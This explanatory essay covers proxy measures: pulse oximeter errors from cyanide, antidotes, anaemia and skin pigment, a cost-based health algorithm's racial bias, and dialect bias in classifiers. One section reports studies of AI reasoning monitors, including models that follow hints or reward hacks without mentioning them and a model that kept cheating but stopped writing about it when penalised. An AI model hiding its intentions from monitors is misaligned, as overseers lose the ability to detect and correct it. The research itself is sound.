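In the last step of releasing energy from food, an enzyme in the cell's mitochondria called cytochrome c oxidase transfers electrons to oxygen. Cyanide binds to the enzyme and blocks that step. Lichtarska, Łydka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complete Recovery Following Intentional Potassium Cyanide Poisoning Despite Delayed Hydroxocobalamin Administration* that oxygen still travels from the lungs to the tissues, but the cells cannot use it. The cells then rely on reactions that need no oxygen and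 produce large amounts of lactate.

Habeb, Kothia and Brooks (2025), in *Unmasking Cyanide Toxicity*, describe a 40-year-old prisoner who collapsed outside his workroom. His oxygen saturation was 98% on a ventilator. The doctors first considered alcohol poisoning, because a mostly empty bottle of isopropyl alcohol lay near him, and then pesticides, because he worked on the prison farm. His lactate rose from 5.3 to 8.9 millimoles per litre (the laboratory's upper limit was 2.2) although he was receiving fluids. The doctors then found that the oxygen pressure was 205 mmHg in an artery and 207 in a vein, so the blood seemed to come back from the tissues with all its oxygen. They gave him the antidote hydroxocobalamin. By the next day his lactate was 0.6, and the arterial and venous pressures were 130 and 61. It later emerged that he had been close to burning plastic, which can release cyanide.

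The evidence for cyanide poisoning in this case is persuasive but not conclusive. The doctors sent a blood sample for cyanide testing, but the result isn't in the report. The two pressures, 205 and 207, would also be this close if both samples had come from an artery by mistake. The laboratory figures include 98% oxyhaemoglobin and 8% carboxyhaemoglobin, which add up to more than 100%, so the 98% is probably the functional saturation.

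### Signs that the cells have stopped using oxygen

Venous blood is informative here because its saturation depends on how much oxygen the tissues have removed. Alqahtani, Alyousef and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Neuropsychiatric Sequelae in a Survivor of Cyanide Toxicity Patient With Arterialization*, name four things that determine it: oxygen uptake, arterial oxygen, haemoglobin concentration and the amount of blood the heart pumps. Roughly,

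venous saturation = arterial saturation − (oxygen used per minute / oxygen the pumped haemoglobin could carry per minute)

A resting adult uses about 250 mL of oxygen a minute, and the heart pumps enough haemoglobin to carry about 1,000 mL. If arterial saturation is 98%, venous saturation is about 73%. If cyanide cuts the uptake to 50 mL, venous saturation rises to 93% and arterial saturation stays at 98%.

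Published cases come close to that figure. *Cyanide Toxicity!! Colour of Blood Says It All* (Panigrahi, Haranath and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman of 36 who had collapsed within minutes of going to the toilet. When her doctors put a line into a large vein in her neck, the blood was so bright that they suspected they had hit an artery. Saturation was 92% in the vein and 97% in the artery, and her lactate was 15. As she came round, she indicated that she had swallowed cyanide. Alqahtani and colleagues' own patient, whom rescuers pulled from a room of burning furniture, had a venous saturation of 95%.

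Neither sign is specific to cyanide. *Diagnostic Modalities in Critical Care* notes that high venous saturation can also reflect poor use of oxygen in septic shock, where it is associated with higher mortality in the later stages. Lactate also rises in many kinds of shock. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Product Characteristics* for hydroxocobalamin lists a lactate above 8 as a sign of cyanide poisoning, but raises the figure to 10 for people who have breathed smoke, because carbon monoxide also raises lactate. The prisoner's 8.9 falls between the two. A falling lactate does not prove that the antidote worked. Lichtarska and colleagues describe a 25-year-old woman found beside an empty packet labelled potassium cyanide, whose lactate fell from 22.0 to 6.3 during intensive care and dialysis, before she received any hydroxocobalamin. No rapid test for cyanide is widely available,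 so doctors have to decide from the history and a combination of imperfect signs.

The oximeter reading does fall once cyanide impairs the patient's breathing. The same woman's saturation was about 92% on admission, when her breathing was shallow and irregular. In *Intramuscular administration of glyoxylate rescues swine from lethal cyanide poisoning*, researchers infused cyanide into pigs until they stopped breathing, and the oximeter reading and arterial oxygen fell together. The device tracked the blood correctly, but the warning came very late.

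### Antidotes that disturb the instruments

Treatment for cyanide poisoning can cause an oximeter error that cyanide itself does not. Panigrahi and colleagues gave their patient sodium nitrite, which converts some haemoglobin to methaemoglobin. Cyanide binds to methaemoglobin in preference to the enzyme, so the cells can use oxygen again. But methaemoglobin also moves the oximeter's reading towards 85%. It carries no oxygen, which is dangerous for someone who already has haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide.

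Hydroxocobalamin, a form of vitamin B12, avoids that trade-off by binding the cyanide directly. Its deep red colour can interfere with optical measurements, but *Impact of Drugs Used in Intensive Care on Routine Coagulation Testing* reports that it absorbs no light above 600 nanometres, so it should hardly affect an oximeter working at 660 and 940. In *Effect of Hydroxocobalamin on Surface Oximetry in Nonexposed Humans*, Cashin, Matlock and colleagues (2013) gave seven healthy volunteers the standard 5-gram dose and tracked their fingertip oximeter readings for an hour. The average change in saturation was zero, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. A University of Calgary information sheet nevertheless warns that readings can drop by 10 to 15%. The volunteer experiment fits the drug's absorption spectrum and deserves more weight, though a study of seven healthy people cannot rule out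 a larger effect in someone in shock.

The evidence of interference is much stronger for the co-oximeter, which is supposed to settle such doubts. Cashin and colleagues note that hydroxocobalamin can make it overestimate haemoglobin, methaemoglobin and carboxyhaemoglobin, and underestimate oxyhaemoglobin. *Hydroxocobalamin and cyanocobalamin interference on co-oximetry based hemoglobin measurements* (2009) tested this on four co-oximeter models by adding the drug to blood samples. The haemoglobin had not changed, but the instruments' algorithms misread the red dye, and the errors differed between models. Two models were barely affected at about 0.5 grams per litre, close to the average peak of 0.58 that the European Medicines Agency gives for a 5-gram dose. One of them also flagged the interference.

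*Evidence for Hydroxocobalamin in Cyanide Toxicity Caused by Smoke Inhalation* reports that 6 of 27 patients had raised methaemoglobin after the drug, with a median peak of 7.1%, and treats the rise as a real chemical effect. It may be, but a co-oximeter that misreads the drug as methaemoglobin would give the same result, and repeating the test on the same model would not reveal the error. The European Medicines Agency advises doctors who want to measure cyanide to draw the blood before giving hydroxocobalamin. A confound table therefore needs entries for the reference instrument, here the co-oximeter, as well as for the pulse oximeter.

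### Anaemia and oxygen content

In anaemia, too, the reading can be accurate and still reassure falsely. Saturation is a percentage of whatever haemoglobin the patient has, so it stays normal when most of the haemoglobin is missing. The quantity that falls is the oxygen content of the blood:

Oxygen content (mL/dL) = 1.34 × Hb × SaO2 + 0.003 × PaO2

Hb is haemoglobin in grams per decilitre, SaO2 is written as a fraction, and PaO2 is the pressure of dissolved oxygen in mmHg. Each gram of haemoglobin can hold about 1.34 mL of oxygen. The last term is the small amount dissolved in the blood itself. At 98% saturation and a PaO2 of 100, the sums for a healthy and an anaemic patient are:

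| Haemoglobin | Bound oxygen | Dissolved oxygen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 g/dL | 1.34 × 15 × 0.98 = 19.7 | 0.3 | 20.0 mL/dL |
| 7 g/dL | 1.34 × 7 × 0.98 = 9.2 | 0.3 | 9.5 mL/dL |

Both patients would have a correct reading of 98%. The first patient's saturation would have to fall to about 47%, low enough to set off alarms, before their blood carried as little oxygen as the second's. Breathing pure oxygen helps the anaemic patient only a little, because a PaO2 of 500 would add about 1.2 mL/dL of dissolved oxygen. The heart can compensate by pumping more blood, so halving the oxygen content does not always halve the supply. But Moon and colleagues warn that a normal SpO2 rules out neither severe anaemia nor poor oxygen delivery. A haemoglobin count would show the anaemia immediately.

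Anaemia can also cause a true measurement error, which is smaller and appears mainly when saturation is low. Severinghaus and Koh (1990), in *Effect of anemia on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, found it by accident. They had been testing oximeters on volunteers breathing low-oxygen gas, and only afterwards noticed that one woman had a haemoglobin of 8. They compared the errors of 13 oximeters on her with their errors on nine people who were not anaemic:

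| True saturation | Extra error in the anaemic volunteer |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | +0.1 points |
| 87.5% | −1.3 |
| 75.1% | −2.7 |
| 61.3% | −5.2 |
| 53.6% | −10.0 |

These negative numbers mean that the display read too low, so the error is falsely alarming. The abstract at one point defines bias as SaO2 minus SpO2, which would reverse that meaning, but the rest of the paper uses the opposite order, and Severinghaus and Koh call the errors "protective" because the devices exaggerated the fall in oxygen. This finding rests on very few people. A second set of tests included a volunteer with a haemoglobin of 10.5, who seems to have been the same woman some months earlier.

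At normal saturation the error almost disappears. Jay and colleagues reported in 1994 that oximeters were accurate in 17 patients with severe anaemia from bleeding, even at a haemoglobin of 2.3, as long as the patients were not also short of oxygen. *Quantifying pulse oximeter accuracy during hypoxemia and severe anemia* (Gylys, Feiner and colleagues, 2023) cites that work and reports tests of three oximeters, priced from $20 to more than $1,000, on diluted human blood pumped through an artificial circulation. At a haemoglobin of about 3.3 and a saturation between 60% and 70%, one device read 6.0 points lower than it had with normal blood, but the other two read 3.8 and 4.9 points higher, which would make a dangerous lack of oxygen look less serious.

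Gylys and colleagues tested only one unit of each model and had to put filters in front of the cheapest to keep it working, so the figures for each device are uncertain. They are still a good reason not to enter "reads low" for every oximeter. Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ* reports that nearly one in ten children in sub-Saharan Africa has a haemoglobin below 7, and many of those who fall ill will also be short of oxygen.

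If a confound table measured the size of each error only against SaO2, it would list zero for cyanide and, at normal saturation, zero for anaemia. A reader could conclude that neither matters. The size column therefore also has to record how far the reading is from the target quantity.

### When the label is a proxy

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the social-science idea of a construct to describe the same problem in algorithms. A construct is something that social scientists want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as a person's risk of committing a crime or the quality of a teacher. They infer it from things they can observe, such as arrests or pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described as algorithmic unfairness come from a mismatch between the construct and what the system actually measures.

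A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs, and valid if it measures the intended thing. Several checks on validity require evidence from outside the system, including whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, whether it also tracks something it should not, and what happens once people act on it. An oximeter on an anaemic patient is reliable and is valid for saturation, and fails only when someone uses it to judge how much oxygen reaches the tissues.

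*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), describes the best-known case in medicine. American hospitals wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest medical need in a programme of extra care, and they used a commercial algorithm to choose them. The algorithm predicted each patient's cost in the following year, a plausible proxy for need because sick people cost more. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients.

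But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. At the score for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

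This algorithm would have passed an audit that compared predicted cost with actual cost. The researchers found the fault only when they also measured patients' health. That measure is imperfect too, because a count of chronic illnesses includes only diagnosed ones, and people who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results, which showed the same pattern. When they trained new models on the same data and changed only the label, the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled, from 14.1% for a model of cost to 26.7% for a model of active chronic illnesses.

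Users can make the same mistake with safety classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to recognise high-stakes conversations. A low score from such a probe is evidence that the stakes are low, and taking it as evidence that the model was behaving honestly would be like using an oximeter to measure a haemoglobin count.

### Written reasoning as a proxy for what drives a model

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to check it for signs of bad intent. The monitor measures what the text contains, but its users usually want to know why the model acts as it does. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects the factors that produced the answer.

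Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' stated reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do so on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

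These models date from early 2025, and the rates need not hold for later ones. Good evidence also shows that written reasoning can be useful despite such results. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one model to detect cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, suggest how to reconcile the findings. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but when a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, it has to write some of them down, where a monitor can find them.

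The gap therefore depends on the task, and training can widen it. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but largely stopped writing about it, so the monitor meant to catch the cheating raised fewer alarms.

Other researchers try to get closer to the cause by translating a model's internal activations into text, usually with a second language model. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods could do well on common benchmarks without access to the first model's activations, because the input text was enough. In controlled tests, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the translating model instead of the first model. However, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that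 its translators could recover facts and harmful tendencies that other researchers had trained into a model and that appeared nowhere in the input. These descriptions can therefore carry information about the model itself, but a fluent description does not prove that it does.

### Why the monitor's own labels cannot show the gap

Suppose a model cheats 1,000 times and mentions it in its reasoning in 20 of those cases, or 2%. Chen and colleagues found a rate of no more than 2% in most of their settings. Suppose also that a monitor flags 95% of reasoning that admits to cheating and 5% of reasoning that does not. It would flag 19 of the 20 admissions and, by accident, 49 of the other 980 cases, and miss the remaining 932.

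The monitor scores well when tested on labels that record whether the text admits to cheating, with false negative and false positive rates of 5% each. Of the 932 missed cases, 931 count as correct decisions because the text contained no admission, and the 49 accidental catches count as false alarms. More labels of the same kind would make these figures more precise but no closer to the 6.8% rate at which the monitor catches cheating. Tuning the monitor to remove its false alarms would lower that rate further.

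The second measurement has to detect the target in a different way from the first. For cheating on programming tasks, it can be a set of hidden tests that show whether the program works, or a record of which files the model changed. To test what caused an answer, researchers can remove the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes. To test a translation of activations, they can train a known fact into the model and check whether the translation recovers it. A second language model that reads the same reasoning text is a poor choice because it lacks the same information as the first, just as a red dye in the blood can mislead every co-oximeter that uses the same algorithm.

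Interventions are limited because people only think to remove causes they suspect. Chen and colleagues could tell that the reasoning left out the hint because they had put the hint there. The doctors in Florida compared arterial with venous blood only after the lactate had kept rising and they could not explain why.

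## Skin pigmentation: a bias that varies by degree

Carbon monoxide and cyanide poisoning are rare, but nearly everyone has some melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, and the amount varies continuously among people. At the same blood oxygen level, a pulse oximeter tends to give a higher reading on darker skin. The difference averages about one percentage point in most studies of patients. It grows when oxygen is low, which is also when a high reading can hide danger. Researchers have disagreed about its size since the 1980s.

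### Why melanin does not fully cancel

Because melanin does not pulse, dividing AC by DC should cancel its effect when the light has a single wavelength. But oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), and a red LED labelled 660 nanometres emits a band of wavelengths around that value. *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement* (Blaney and Fantini, 2026) gives the usual width of this band as roughly 20 to 50 nanometres.

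Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the red light that gets through has a longer average wavelength than the light the LED emitted. Deoxygenated haemoglobin absorbs less at those longer wavelengths. Each pulse therefore dims the red light by a smaller fraction, R falls, and the displayed saturation rises. Melanin shifts the infrared light too, but haemoglobin's absorption changes little with wavelength in that region, so that shift has little effect on the reading.

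In an invented example, a red LED emits 1,000 units of light at each of two wavelengths, and each heartbeat dims the shorter wavelength by 1.2% and the longer by 0.8%. The detector records a pulse of 20 units in 2,000, or 1%. Now add melanin that lets through 40% of the shorter-wavelength light and 60% of the longer. The pulse becomes 4.8 + 4.8 = 9.6 units in 1,000, or 0.96%. If the infrared pulse stays at 1%, R drops from 1 to 0.96, and the textbook line 110 − 25R gives 86% instead of 85%. The error nearly disappears when the blood is full of oxygen, because oxygenated haemoglobin absorbs red light weakly and about equally across the LED's band.

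Blaney and Fantini simulated this effect. Melanin did not change the curve from R to saturation when the light had a single wavelength, but it did when the LEDs had an emission spectrum 50 nanometres wide. With those LEDs, the error grew as melanin increased and saturation fell.

In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) imitated melanin with a nail polish that also absorbs short red wavelengths more than long ones. They painted it on a glass slide and put the slide between an oximeter and an artificial finger supplied with human blood. The polish made an LED oximeter read increasingly high as the oxygen fell, but did not affect a laser oximeter, whose red light spans less than a nanometre. They then tested both kinds on nine volunteers with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. Relative to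 arterial blood, the two LED models read 0.8 and 2.2 points higher on dark skin, and the laser devices 0.3 points higher. Four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the laser device, and the sample of volunteers was small. The nail polish result is more convincing, because it follows from the physics and a competitor could easily repeat it.

Mount Sinai's *Scientists Reveal Cause of Skin-Color Bias in Pulse Oximetry* (2024) presented the LED explanation as the answer, after an experiment on 31 people by Bierman, Benner and Rea. Other causes may contribute. Melanin could also change the ratio of the distances that infrared and red light travel, and the calibration curve depends on that ratio. Blaney and Fantini discuss an earlier simulation by Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, in which calibration curves differed between skin tones even though the light had no spread. Blaney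 and Fantini suspect that the difference came from some of the simulation's modelling choices, such as treating venous blood as part of the pulse, but they accept that the two effects may add up.

Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues compared pigmented and unpigmented skin on the same pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025). Pigment made the red signal less responsive to changes in oxygen and had a smaller effect on the infrared signal. Both patches had the same animal's blood beneath them, so differences in health or treatment can't explain the result. The comparison does not separate the effect of the spread of the LED's wavelengths from the effect of changes in the light's path.

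A third possible cause is a weak signal, because dark skin leaves less light for the detector. Al-Halawani and colleagues review a study of 278 emergency patients in which poor signals were more common in dark skin, but the readings were no less accurate. Noise from a weak signal should also scatter the readings more than it raises them.

The bias occurs because melanin affects R. Many writers instead attribute it to calibrating the device on mostly light-skinned volunteers, but the choice of volunteers only determines who gets the errors. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, estimate that about 85% of the usual calibration group has light skin. If melanin had no effect on R, a group of any skin tone would produce the same curve. Because it does have an effect, calibrating on mostly dark-skinned volunteers would make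 the device read too low on light skin.

The effect of the LED's spread is therefore well established as physics, as is the dependence on who took part in the calibration. Nobody has yet shown how much of the error in real patients comes from that spread and how much from light paths or weak signals.

### Volunteers in the laboratory

Laboratory tests of skin-tone bias follow the same procedure as calibration. Bickler and colleagues (2005) tested 11 dark-skinned and 10 light-skinned volunteers. According to Al-Halawani and colleagues, the oximeters in that study read 3.56 points too high on dark skin and 0.37 points too high on light skin at low saturation. Feiner and colleagues (2007) tested 36 volunteers. On intermediate and dark skin, the average error was between 2.4 and 3.6 points at true saturations of 70–80%, and between 4.5 and 4.9 points at 60–70%. Five of the six combinations of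 oximeter and probe overestimated in this way; the exception was a Masimo device with an adhesive probe.

Saturations this low are uncommon even in intensive care, so these experiments measure the error where it is largest. They also leave out illness, which often reduces blood flow to the fingers.

Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues (2024), in *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry*, examined blood flow and pigmentation together. They took 9,763 pairs of readings from 146 healthy volunteers, using one Nellcor and one Masimo oximeter. They measured perfusion (blood flow through the finger) as the percentage of the infrared light that pulsed, and called anything below 1% low. In light-skinned volunteers, only low perfusion was associated with readings that were too high. In volunteers with medium or dark skin, the error grew both with low perfusion and with lack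 of oxygen.

They counted a diagnosis as missed when the display showed 92–96% and the true saturation was below 88%. At low perfusion, the frequency of missed diagnoses was 1.1% for light skin, 8.2% for medium skin and 21.1% for dark skin. These figures combine results from two rather different devices. In *Prospective Clinical Study of Pulse Oximeter Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, Hendrickson, Bickler and colleagues report that the frequency for dark-skinned volunteers with low perfusion was 30% with the Masimo device and 8% with the Nellcor.

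### Evidence from hospitals

Jubran and Tobin (1990) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood in 54 intensive-care patients. The readings averaged 3.3 points too high in the 29 Black patients and 2.2 points too high in the 25 White patients. They also varied more in the Black patients, with a standard deviation of 2.7 against 1.8.

The subject drew far more attention after Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples in the records of about 10,000 patients. When the oximeter read 92–96% at a Michigan hospital, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In a second set of records, from several hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

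Records provide large samples, but nobody collected them for this purpose. Hendrickson and colleagues list several weaknesses, three of which directly affect the reference measurement or the grouping of patients. First, staff did not always take the reading and the blood sample at the same moment. If a patient's oxygen fell in between, an accurate reading would count as a miss. This inflates the figures for both groups, but it would create a gap between them only if the timing of the measurements or the stability of patients' oxygen also differed by race.

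Second, some hospital laboratories report fractional saturation. In people with normal blood it is up to about 3 points below functional saturation, so an accurate oximeter appears to read too high, again for everyone. Third, the records contain race but not skin colour. Hendrickson and colleagues found a wide range of skin tones within each racial group, so sorting patients by race probably blurs a real effect of pigment. Sorting by race can also introduce differences in illness or treatment that have nothing to do with light.

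The records do show the wider scatter in readings found in the laboratory. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Skin pigment affects oxygen monitor* (2022) reports that among intensive-care patients with readings of 92–96%, Black patients were more likely than White patients to have low oxygen and also more likely to have high oxygen. Subtracting a fixed number from the displayed reading would not correct errors in both directions.

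### The pooled estimate

*The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (Shi, Goodall and colleagues, 2022) combined 32 studies with 6,505 participants and left out comparisons with fractional saturation. On average, oximeters read 1.11 percentage points too high in people with dark skin (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.93) and 0.35 points too low in people with light skin (−1.36 to 0.67). In people described as Black, they read 1.52 points too high on average.

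The dark-skin estimate comes from 221 people in eight studies, and almost none of the variation between the studies' results was due to chance. When Shi and colleagues removed the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.87 and its interval included zero. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for dark skin and low for race. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024) was more critical of the literature, judging 28 of 44 studies to be at high risk of bias.

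Al-Halawani and colleagues report that 22 of 28 studies found that oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation in people with darker skin. That count is weaker evidence of bias by skin tone than it seems, because it includes studies in which the oximeter read too high for everyone. In the study of emergency patients, for example, the average error was 2.2 percentage points on dark skin and 2.5 on light skin.

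### Two prospective studies

Two recent studies measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records the colour of reflected light, and took each blood sample at the same time as the oximeter reading. The first, EquiOx, followed 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* reports that the oximeters usually read too low, with a median error of −1.7 points overall and a negative median in every group. After adjustment for other factors, dark skin raised the reading by 0.5 points compared with light skin, which on average brought it closer to the true value.

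The dangerous cases do not show up in the average. A fifth of the readings were too high, and these were more common in patients with dark skin, low perfusion or low oxygen. Carolyn Hendrickson, who led the study, said in the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025) that readings were also much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers manufacturers use to validate the oximeters.

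*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports the second study, EXAKT, which is the largest of its kind. The researchers tested five cheap fingertip models that England's National Health Service had lent to people with COVID-19 for use at home. They collected 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. For the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on typical dark skin than on typical light skin.

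All five models overestimated saturation when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. Dark skin therefore increased the error in patients who were short of oxygen and reduced it in many who were not. Oximeters overestimate oxygen in darker skin only below a certain saturation, which differs between models, although the Intensive Care Society, in *NIHR pulse oximetry study* (2026), welcomed the result as confirmation that they do so systematically.

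The health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if the display fell to 94% or less. Martin and colleagues calculated how often the display would stay above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower. Depending on the model, this false negative rate was 1.2–26.9% for light skin and 7.6–62.2% for dark skin. The gap between skin tones ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points, far larger than the shift in the average reading might suggest. False positive rates fell as skin became darker.

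### Why the results differ

Shi and colleagues' figures imply a difference of about 1.5 points between dark and light skin, but results vary widely between studies. The table includes a laboratory study by Barker and Wilson that found almost no difference with Masimo's SET signal-processing technology.

| Study | People tested | Record of skin tone | Error on darker skin minus error on lighter skin |
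|---|---|---|---|
| Bickler and colleagues | 21 volunteers, at low saturation | Race | +3.2 points |
| Jubran and Tobin | 54 intensive-care patients | Judged by eye | +1.1 |
| Barker and Wilson | 75 volunteers | Race | −0.15 |
| Pologe and colleagues, LED devices | 18 volunteers | Colour chart | +0.8 and +2.2 |
| EquiOx | 631 intensive-care patients | Spectrophotometer | +0.5, adjusted |
| Martin and colleagues | 903 intensive-care patients | Spectrophotometer | +0.6 to +1.5 |

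Much of this variation comes from the devices. In one study of 394 intensive-care patients, Masimo oximeters tended to read too low and Philips oximeters too high. In EXAKT, the best oximeter model on dark skin missed 7.6% of low saturations, while the worst model on light skin missed 26.9%. A dark-skinned patient with a good device could therefore be safer than a light-skinned patient with a bad one.

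The range of saturation also matters. Bickler and Feiner deliberately lowered volunteers' saturation to levels that hospitals try to prevent, whereas only 95 of the 5,656 blood samples in EXAKT were below 88%. The saturation range may also explain why EquiOx found such a small average difference even though perfusion was low in most of its observations. Hendrickson and colleagues report that most blood samples in the first part of the study were above 90%, where melanin should have little effect.

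Studies may not measure the skin that the light passes through. Pologe and colleagues point out that dark fingers are often much lighter beyond the base of the nail, so moving the clip slightly can change the amount of melanin in the light's path. Martin and colleagues, for example, measured colour on the back of the hand. Race is an even rougher substitute for skin colour at the sensor. MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* gives average errors in EquiOx of −2.4 points for White patients, −1.5 for Black patients and −1.4 for Asian patients. The Black and Asian averages are almost equal, which would be odd if race simply stood for darkness of skin.

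### Results from manufacturers

Masimo disputes that its devices have a clinically important bias. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports the company's announcement of early results from INSPIRE, a hospital study of its SET technology. In 50 patients, the researchers found no meaningful difference between light and dark skin and no case of occult hypoxaemia, although perfusion was low in nearly 40% of the samples. The study's design is better than that of the record searches because it used synchronised readings and measured skin colour with an instrument.

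The absence of missed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the announcement does not give the number of samples with a true saturation below 88%, the only ones in which the oximeter could have missed a case. If they were as rare as in EXAKT, fewer than two in every hundred samples tested the device's ability to detect them. The full study is planned to include 502 patients. Its results will need to be weighed against the 30% miss rate that Gudelunas and colleagues found for a Masimo device in volunteers with low perfusion. Funding for that experiment came from foundations and from the laboratory's income from testing oximeters. Britain's public health research funder paid for EXAKT, and the researchers reported no financial links to interested companies.

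Other companies have since released devices they present as fairer. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an ARMS of 1.6% across skin tones, and Medtronic has a new processor designed for more consistent readings. ARMS is of little use for assessing this problem because it combines average error with random scatter. Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in ARMS across skin tones, even where miss rates differed severalfold.

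### Effects on treatment

A falsely high reading can delay treatment when doctors use a threshold to decide who receives it. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) studied 1,216 patients with COVID-19 and found that overestimates in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients contributed to doctors recognizing late, or not at all, that these patients qualified for treatment. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* also cites evidence that patients with darker skin receive less supplemental oxygen. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Research Highlights How Racial Bias in Pulse Oximeters Affects Black Patients* (2026) reports that Black patients who need extra oxygen are probably also missing follow-up care.

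In the records of 87,971 patients, Wong and colleagues (2021) found hidden low oxygen in 6.9% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients. Patients who had it were more likely to have failing organs a day later and to die in hospital. This association does not show how many deaths the oximeter's error caused, because low perfusion, which makes an oximeter miss low oxygen, is also a sign of severe illness. Some of these patients would have died even if the display had been correct.

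The error may also affect diagnoses that depend on a fall in saturation. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, on people whose breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer of the events visible in the airflow in Black participants than in White participants. This result is consistent with an oximeter that overestimates more as oxygen falls, which would make each drop look smaller. Differences in how far people's oxygen really drops could also explain the result, and only arterial blood measurements could distinguish the two explanations.

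Patients with lighter skin get more false alarms, which can lead to oxygen or other treatment they do not need.

### A confound without a zero point

A confound table can record the effect of methylene blue because readings can be compared before and after the injection, but melanin has no such baseline. Benner and colleagues found no oximeter measurements from people without melanin, so they drew a straight line through the average errors for White and Black patients and extended it to zero melanin. From this line they predict that single-wavelength light would reduce occult hypoxaemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. They used only two points and attributed the whole difference between the groups to melanin, so the percentages are speculative. Light-skinned patients would plausibly benefit too, since their melanin also shifts the light.

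Without a baseline, the makeup of the calibration group determines which skin tone counts as normal. The size column then needs a curve, or at least values for several skin tones across the range, along with the name of the device. A single figure for "dark skin" would be too high for some people and too low for others.

It also needs the measurement conditions. Suppose a laboratory tests pigmentation only on volunteers with good perfusion, and tests low perfusion only on volunteers with light skin. It might find small errors both times without ever testing dark skin and low perfusion together, the combination that produced Gudelunas and colleagues' 21.1%. Testing every combination of conditions is expensive, but this one was predictable, because low perfusion is common in the patients whose oxygen most needs monitoring.

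"Falsely reassuring" is also too simple an entry for the direction column. A device that reads low on everyone will raise fewer false alarms on dark skin, so an audit of false alarms alone would make it look better for dark-skinned patients. A separate threshold for each skin tone could even out the misses, but it would not make the device equally good for everyone. Martin and colleagues found that the AUROC also tended to fall as skin became darker, meaning the readings themselves separated low from adequate oxygen less well. Changing the light source addresses the measurement itself, as does calibrating to the individual, which is the approach of a prototype described in Tufts University's *New Pulse Oximeter Adapts to Skin Color*. For text classifiers, the nearest counterpart to skin pigmentation is probably dialect, which people also use to varying degrees.

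## Dialect and language bias in safety classifiers

Because people mix dialect with standard forms, researchers often use a model to estimate the probability that a text is in a given dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used a model trained on 60 million tweets. Dialect should be irrelevant to what a safety classifier measures, just as skin pigmentation should be irrelevant to what an oximeter measures, because a threat is no less threatening in Jamaican English. Dialect is also scarce in training data, as dark skin is among the volunteers used to calibrate oximeters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets used to train language models.

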